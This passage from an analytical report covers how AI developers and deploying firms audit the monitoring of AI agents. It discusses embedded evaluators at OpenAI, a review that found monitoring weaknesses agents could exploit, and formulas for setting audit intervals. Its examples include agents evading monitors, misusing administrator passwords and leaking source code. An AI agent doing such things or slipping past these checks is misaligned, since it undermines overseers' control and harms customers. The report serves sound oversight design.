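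Closeness can also erode independence. An evaluator who spends months with a team may start to share its assumptions, hesitate to embarrass people she likes, or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues list measures that financial auditing uses against bias from familiarity and self-interest, such as public registers of conflicts and waiting periods before an auditor may join a client. US law bars some senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from a bank they examined.

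Charnock and colleagues also cite that rule, but mainly as a way to protect secrets, and they suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a developer's competitors. That waiting period would not cover a job offer from the developer itself, which is the greater threat to an evaluator's judgement. A contract could restrict both kinds of move. Nobody yet knows how serious the problem is for AI evaluators, because the engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI in the first ten months of 2026 lasted about three weeks at most.

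Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A developer that denies a request for information should tell the evaluator why. A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board. They also mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. That might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but readers would see mostly favourable reports and have no way of knowing how many others were never published.

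### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research piloted this kind of access when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and that they used company devices that never left the premises. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring.

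The public got only a summary of the 61-page report, and the terms for redactions were stricter than in some of METR's earlier work. In its risk report on four AI companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Wijk and colleagues made the same statement about OpenAI in August. Such statements let readers know whether the missing material matters without seeing it. In October the two organisations could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but they said they expected more transparency in future.

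OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that independent evaluators found in its production safeguards. Auditors would call this unverified statement a management representation, because the fixes rest on the company's word until someone retests the safeguards. If Larkfield's auditor had found a similar weakness, the bank would be wise to wait for her retest before connecting the agents to its own systems.

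### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote the terms:

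| Assessor | Task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months inside OpenAI and assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed | It covers one training run, and a second assessment, of the monitoring, still depends on an agreed scope |
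| Transluce | Examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal computations during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are closest to a financial auditor's, because Apollo has the right to list the questions it could not assess, much as an auditor can issue a qualified opinion. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

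Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. thezvi mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping assurance work strictly separate from consulting and requiring auditors to disclose financial ties.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Amodei had called embedded evaluators key to such checks.

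Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment.

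The terms support much of what the former employees say, though people who have lost their jobs at a company may judge it harshly. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something her managers would dislike is unlikely to come forward under those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

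Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. The point about standards is only partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that covers access limits and publication restrictions, and had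 outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments.

Apollo's four months and its access to internal records resemble the AAL-2 assurance level. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas she samples are representative, which is less safe to assume when the company decides whom she may interview. The assessments could still find serious faults, but they would provide less reassurance if they found none.

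### What laws and pledges require

OpenAI signed these agreements voluntarily and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could break its commitment and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

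The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can decline to sign, requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessments could also supply evidence for the summaries of internal risks that California's SB 53 requires every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Because the auditor checks compliance, a developer whose framework sets low standards for monitoring could pass without its customers learning what the monitoring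 misses.

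## How to combine the two and how often to audit

Illinois chose annual audits. Whether that is often enough for a company like Larkfield depends on how many faults its monitoring misses and how much harm each one does before anyone notices. With rough estimates of both, Larkfield can work out how often to audit and whether it would gain more by spending the audit money on better monitoring.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

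Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown equipment in chemical plants face a similar problem. A valve may be stuck for months without anyone noticing, because it only has to close in an emergency. Automatic diagnostics detect some faults almost at once. To find the rest, staff run periodic proof tests, in which they operate the equipment to see whether it works. IEC 61508, an international standard for such equipment, distinguishes between these two groups of faults.

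Larkfield can also have faults that last until somebody finds them, such as a secret administrator account or a setting that lets agents read customer records. Five numbers determine how long they last:

- λ (lambda), the number of lasting faults that arise each year
- *c*, the share of them that the monitoring catches
- *d*, the average delay before it catches them
- *T*, the time between audits
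- *p*, the chance that an audit finds a fault the monitoring has missed

If the monitoring catches a fault, the fault lasts for *d* on average. Otherwise it has to wait for an auditor. It can start at any point between two audits, so the average wait for the next one is half an interval, or *T*/2. If that audit misses it, the fault lasts another whole interval. Finding a fault takes 1/*p* audits on average, so 1/*p* − 1 of them fail, and each failure adds *T*. The total wait is *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), which simplifies to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

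**mean undetected time per fault = *c*·*d* + (1 − *c*)·*T*·(1/*p* − 1/2)**

Suppose two lasting faults arise at Larkfield each year, the monitoring catches 90% of them almost immediately, and a yearly audit has an 80% chance of finding each remaining fault. The monitoring then misses one fault every five years on average, and each missed fault lasts an average of nine months. That comes to about 55 undetected fault-days a year.

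| Arrangement | Fault-days a year |
|---|---|
| Yearly audits, monitoring catches 90% | 55 |
| Audits every six months instead | 27 |
| Monitoring catches 95% instead | 27 |
| Audits that find every fault | 37 |
| Yearly audits without monitoring | 548 |

Halving the audit interval helps exactly as much as halving the share of faults that the monitoring misses, so Larkfield should choose whichever is cheaper. Faster reviewers would hardly help, because even if every detection took as long to deal with as the misused password did (45.5 hours), the delays would add only about three fault-days a year.

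Without audits, the faults that the monitoring misses accumulate. They would cause about 37 fault-days in the first year and 329 in the fifth.

The share *c* differs from the detection rate for single events. If a lasting fault appears every day, monitoring that catches a random 56% of cases would still find it within about two days on average, because each day is another chance to detect it. The faults left for the auditor are therefore mostly those in blind spots.

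### The cheapest interval

Let *A* be the cost of an audit and *H* the harm that one undetected fault does in a year. Larkfield pays *A*/*T* a year for audits and suffers λ(1 − *c*)·*H*·*T*·(1/*p* − 1/2) a year in harm from the faults that await them. Lengthening the interval reduces the first cost and raises the second in proportion. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the cheapest interval:

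***T*\* = √( *A* / ( λ(1 − *c*)·*H*·(1/*p* − 1/2) ) )**

If an audit costs $300,000 and an undetected fault does $10 million of harm a year, the cheapest interval between audits is about 5.4 months.

| Time between audits | Cost of audits per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $300,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Six months | $600,000 | $750,000 | $1,350,000 |
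| 5.4 months | $671,000 | $671,000 | $1,342,000 |
| Three months | $1,200,000 | $375,000 | $1,575,000 |
| One month | $3,600,000 | $125,000 | $3,725,000 |

Larkfield can round to six months, since the difference is less than $10,000 a year. Rough estimates are good enough for the other inputs too, because the formula takes a square root. If the harm were $40 million a year, four times the estimate, the interval would only halve, to 2.7 months.

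An audit can cost more than planned. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face but needed six, and that their AI-assisted analysis alone used roughly $400,000 in API credits. If Larkfield's audits cost $700,000 each, the cheapest interval between them would be 8.2 months.

A manager who overestimates how many faults the monitoring detects will audit too rarely. Suppose Larkfield planted 60 different lasting faults and its monitoring again found 48. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, which gives a cheapest audit interval of 3.8 months, but at the lower confidence limit of 68% the cheapest interval is three months. A cautious manager would audit every three months until she had run more tests.

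The formula also gives the value of better monitoring. If Larkfield raised *c* from 90% to 95%, it could audit every 7.6 months and its total yearly cost would fall by about $390,000, so the improvement would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

### Where the model breaks

The model assumes that each audit has an 80% chance of finding a fault, even if earlier audits missed it. That is reasonable if the auditor missed the fault because she sampled the wrong week. But she may find 80% of faults because she can recognise four kinds out of five, in which case she will miss the fifth kind every time. Larkfield would then acquire a permanent fault about every 25 years. More frequent audits by the same person wouldn't help, but a different auditor or method might.

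An audit may also be worst at finding the faults that the monitoring misses. For example, an auditor who starts from the monitor's flags will rarely find faults that the monitor passed as harmless. If she finds 80% of faults in general but only 40% of the ones the monitor missed, fault-days rise from 55 to 146. Srivastava would treat two safeguards as possibly correlated until someone has tested them with both impaired. For Larkfield, this means measuring *p* with faults that the monitoring is known to miss.

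Some harm happens all at once. Once an agent has copied source code to a public website, finding out after a week rather than a year does little to reduce the loss. Larkfield has to block such actions or stop them as they happen. An audit can still help if it finds a weakness before an agent uses it, so the auditor should look for weaknesses as well as past leaks.

Finally, some problems end before the auditor arrives. Suppose an agent misuses a customer's records for two days and then stops, and the auditor visits for one week a year. The misuse overlaps the visit only if it starts during that week or in the two days before it, a chance of 9 in 365, or about 2.5%. Logs let the auditor examine misuse that has already ended. If Larkfield keeps them for 180 days, a yearly auditor can examine about half of all such events, and if it keeps them for a year, all of them. Logs should therefore last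 at least as long as the interval between audits. Keeping them for two intervals would give each audit a chance to find what the previous one missed.

### Fixed or unpredictable dates

The model also assumes that Larkfield behaves the same way all year. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that American nursing homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and increased it as the next one approached. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but the homes can guess roughly when. Patients' survival rose and fell with that effort.

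A company that reports its own figures could exploit known dates more deliberately. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated firms that report a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks some of the rounds. One firm knew the audit dates, so it reported truthfully in the rounds the auditor would check and added five percentage points in the others. The auditor never saw a discrepancy. A rule that increased the number of audits after a suspicious result did not help, because no result looked suspicious. Choosing the dates at random did not help either while the firm could see them in advance, but the firm no longer always escaped detection once the auditor kept them private. The simulation shows that this strategy can work, but it does not measure how often real firms use it.

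Unpredictable audits leave faults undetected for longer on average. A schedule is least predictable when an audit is equally likely on any day, however recently the last one took place. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such a plan "memoryless" because the dates of past inspections don't help anyone predict the next. The gaps between audits vary in length, and a fault is more likely to start in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the calendar. With perfect audits once a year on average, the mean wait from a fault's start to the next audit rises from six months to twelve. With audits that find 80% of faults, Larkfield's 55 fault-days would become 91, and it would need five audits every three years instead of three to get back to 55.

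A compromise that adds much less delay is to audit on one random day in each calendar year. The mean wait with perfect audits is then seven months. The drawback is that a company audited in January knows it won't be audited again until at least the following January, and nursing homes relaxed during gaps like this.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best schedule for a regulator inspecting a firm that cares about its reputation. Fixed dates are best if the regulator mainly wants information, because she can wait until she is uncertain enough for an inspection to be worth its cost. Random inspections are best if she mainly wants to keep the firm working hard. If both matter, she leaves a firm alone for a set period after each inspection. She then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random, with an inspection equally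 likely at any time.

The best timing also depends on the kind of work. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, studied an employee who can work or shirk on a long project. Predictable inspections are best when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Maintaining a monitor mostly prevents breakdowns, which favours random dates, although neither model was designed for AI companies.

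The measured benefit of surprise is modest. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that unpredictable timing would increase nursing homes' effort by the same amount as a 10% increase in inspections, with little loss of information. Surprise may be worth more at Larkfield, where reviewers can start reading flags more carefully overnight, and less for anything that takes months to change. Announced inspections are still useful for comparisons. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that because nursing homes prepare for inspections, the ratings probably don't show how good a home is in absolute terms, but they do predict which homes are better than others. A bank could similarly use announced audits to compare Larkfield with a competitor, while distrusting the exact detection rate in either report.

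Surprise visits to AI developers also raise practical problems. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company may need time to vet the visitors and give them secure computers, or may have to pause a training run. Larkfield can avoid most of these problems by completing the contract and background checks and setting up the computer accounts in January, leaving only the date open.

Surprise audits do not protect against weak evidence. The simulated auditor accepted a report if it was within the margin of error of the true figure. For a reported rate of 40%, that margin is about three percentage points when the report covers 1,000 cases, but nearly ten when it covers 100. A firm that exaggerated by five points could therefore pass an audit every round by reporting on fewer cases. Burnat and Davidson counter this by flagging any report based on fewer than 500 cases, and Larkfield's auditor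 could likewise require a minimum sample size.

### Choosing claim by claim

Larkfield makes several claims about its agents and its monitoring, and each can have its own schedule and combination of methods. The faster a claim can become false, the more often someone should check it. If harm would follow within minutes, Larkfield needs prevention or live monitoring, because a later check can only find the damage. If the problem leaves a lasting record, someone can look for it months later. Software should do the checks it can do reliably, since repeating them takes little effort. If the people responsible for the work would benefit from a favourable answer, someone else should do the checking.

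| Larkfield's claim | What decides the choice | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| No agent uses an administrator's password outside its task | It can become false on any day and do harm within hours, but each use is in the logs and a program can count it | Continuous check, with monthly seeded tests |
| No agent copies source code to an outside website | The harm is immediate and permanent, and the monitoring misses most cases | Blocking of uploads, with audits that try to get past the block |
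| Every session reaches the monitor | It can become false whenever someone adds a server, but software can compare two counts | Nightly count, with an auditor who gets the bill directly from the model developer |
| Reviewers escalate real problems | Their judgement drifts over months, and they behave differently when they expect a test | Unannounced tests by someone outside the team |
| Someone can stop the agents at any hour | It changes with staff and rotas, and leaves no trace until an emergency | Unannounced drill twice a year |
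| The limitations register leaves out no known gap | Managers may prefer to omit some, and software can't judge what they knew | Independent audit, with private interviews |

Some claims call for a continuous check that software can't reliably do. One is the claim that a reviewer judged a flag correctly, because a mistake can let harm through within the hour. Larkfield could have a second reviewer check the most dangerous flags the same day and test the rest occasionally.

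### Two published timetables

Brundage and colleagues also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, reach a similar timetable, but by weighing how quickly audit findings become outdated against the burden on the staff who have to answer the auditors' questions.

| What the auditor examines | Brundage and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
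|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Every year or six months | Every year |
| Security and monitoring systems | Every year or six months for overall security and incident response; continuous checks of settings | Every year for stable controls; continuous auditing where findings become outdated quickly |
| Models | At training runs, releases and changes after training | Every six or three months for the highest risks |
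| Incidents and other surprises | A review after the event | A quick review with limited assurance, finished in six to eight weeks |

They differ most over models. Gomez and colleagues cite one major release about every 110 days, so reviews at each release would come about as often as quarterly ones. But a calendar review can fall two months after a release, and the company will have relied on the model in the meantime. Reviewing at each release seems better, with a calendar date as a backstop in case the company goes a long time without releasing a model.

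Gomez and colleagues are more cautious about frequent audits. Full audits every three or six months are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries, because each can take weeks of preparation, interviews and follow-up. They would reserve audits this frequent for the areas that change fastest and for the period after a serious incident. They also warn that governance audits, which become outdated most slowly, can fail to reflect the actual state of an organization's systems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software.

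Srivastava sets the frequency of checks by how serious a risk's consequences are. For the most urgent risks, his default is a daily check of the warning signs, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards, and permission to operate for at most 90 days at a time. For the least urgent, the warning signs get a monthly check and everything else happens once a year. If a company lacks the resources for every check, it must list the ones it skipped for its governance committee, and it can't move the risks to a less urgent category instead.

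All three timetables rest on judgement, and none comes with data on how many more problems a shorter interval would find. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment and accept periodic reviews of frontier developers only as a stopgap. They say periodic reviews may work as well as continuous assessment where systems change slowly, but expect this to be uncommon at these developers. Larkfield uses models that others build, so the case for a permanent evaluator there is weaker.

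Complicated audit schedules may not be worth the effort. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites research on inspecting a single part of a structure such as a bridge. Inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated chance of failure passes a fixed threshold, performed about as well as mathematically optimal plans. Bridge wear is better understood than misbehavior by AI agents, but that leaves Larkfield with even less information for tuning a complicated plan.

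### Reviews triggered by events

Many faults start when something changes, but the model treats faults as equally likely to start on any day. Suppose half of the faults that Larkfield's monitoring misses begin with a new AI model, and a short review two weeks after each change finds 80% of those. The yearly audit must find the rest. The total falls from 55 fault-days a year to about 34, and the short review can be much cheaper than a full audit because it covers only what the new AI model affects.

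Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers for a review, including a major increase in a model's capabilities, access to new tools, changes to the monitoring or to agents' permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. But evaluators usually depend on the company to tell them that a trigger has occurred, and the company may argue that a change was too small to count.

Larkfield can remove much of that discretion by having software notify the auditor whenever the agents' model version, the monitor or the list of approved websites changes. A person still has to report incidents. Larkfield's contract could define an incident as any problem that a customer or another outsider noticed first.

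Even good monitoring fails some seeded tests, so a review needs a threshold for the number of failures that triggers it. Larkfield's monitoring normally misses about 10% of password misuse. If the company runs 20 tests a month and calls for a review when six or more fail, normal monitoring will cause a needless review about once every seven years. If the miss rate rises to 40%, the chance of a review in any given month is 87%. The threshold should be much stricter for a safeguard that is supposed to be absolute, such as the network filter, where a single forbidden upload getting through should trigger a review.

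### A timetable for Larkfield

For 2027, Larkfield plans two outside audits, close to the cheapest interval of 5.4 months. It announces the one in March. The auditor picks the date of the other, between July and December, and tells nobody at the company. The limitations register determines most of what they examine:

| Entry in the register | What the auditor does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Copied source code: the monitoring misses 78% | Plants new sessions and tries to get files past the network filter, including through the approved site that hosts public code | March, before the entry expires |
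| Harm spread over several sessions: no estimate, untested | Plants harmful changes that an agent spreads over three to ten sessions | March |
| 100 sessions a month never reach the monitor | Gets the bill from the model developer, identifies the missing sessions and reads them | Both audits |
| Reviewers close flags on real problems | Re-examines closed flags without seeing the agent's explanation | Unannounced audit |
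| Work through employees' personal AI accounts: Larkfield may not read them | Asks engineers in private which services they use and why | Unannounced audit |

Between audits, software counts the sessions from each server every night, and a security engineer runs the monthly seeded tests. Within two weeks of a new model, she also repeats the tests behind every entry that depends on the model. The auditor does a short review after any incident or failed test, even if the next full audit is only a month away.

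The fields of each entry help the auditor plan her work. The description of the problem and the activity affected help her decide what to plant and where. She attacks the compensating measure because Larkfield relies on it while the gap is open. The expiry date is the deadline for the retest, and the list of decisions shows who needs the result.

An auditor who followed only the register would miss whatever it omits. Larkfield therefore leaves a fifth of her time for subjects she chooses herself, some at random. Anything she finds becomes a new entry in the register, with an owner and an expiry date, and helps determine what the next audit covers. Srivastava also sets aside part of the budget for random audits, which don't depend on anyone's earlier opinion of where the risks are.

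Larkfield can also use the auditor's findings to correct the interval. Over several years, audits should find lasting faults about as fast as the monitoring lets them through, so Larkfield can count these faults instead of estimating λ and *c* separately. The count should leave out the first audit, which also finds faults left over from earlier years. After that, Larkfield expects 0.2 faults a year. If the auditor found two in one year, that estimate would almost certainly be too low, since chance would produce that result less than 2% of the time. If the true rate were one a year, the cheapest interval would fall to 2.4 months, or five audits a year. Halving the share of faults that the monitoring misses would then save about $880,000 a year, so Larkfield should look at repairing the monitor before paying for the extra audits.
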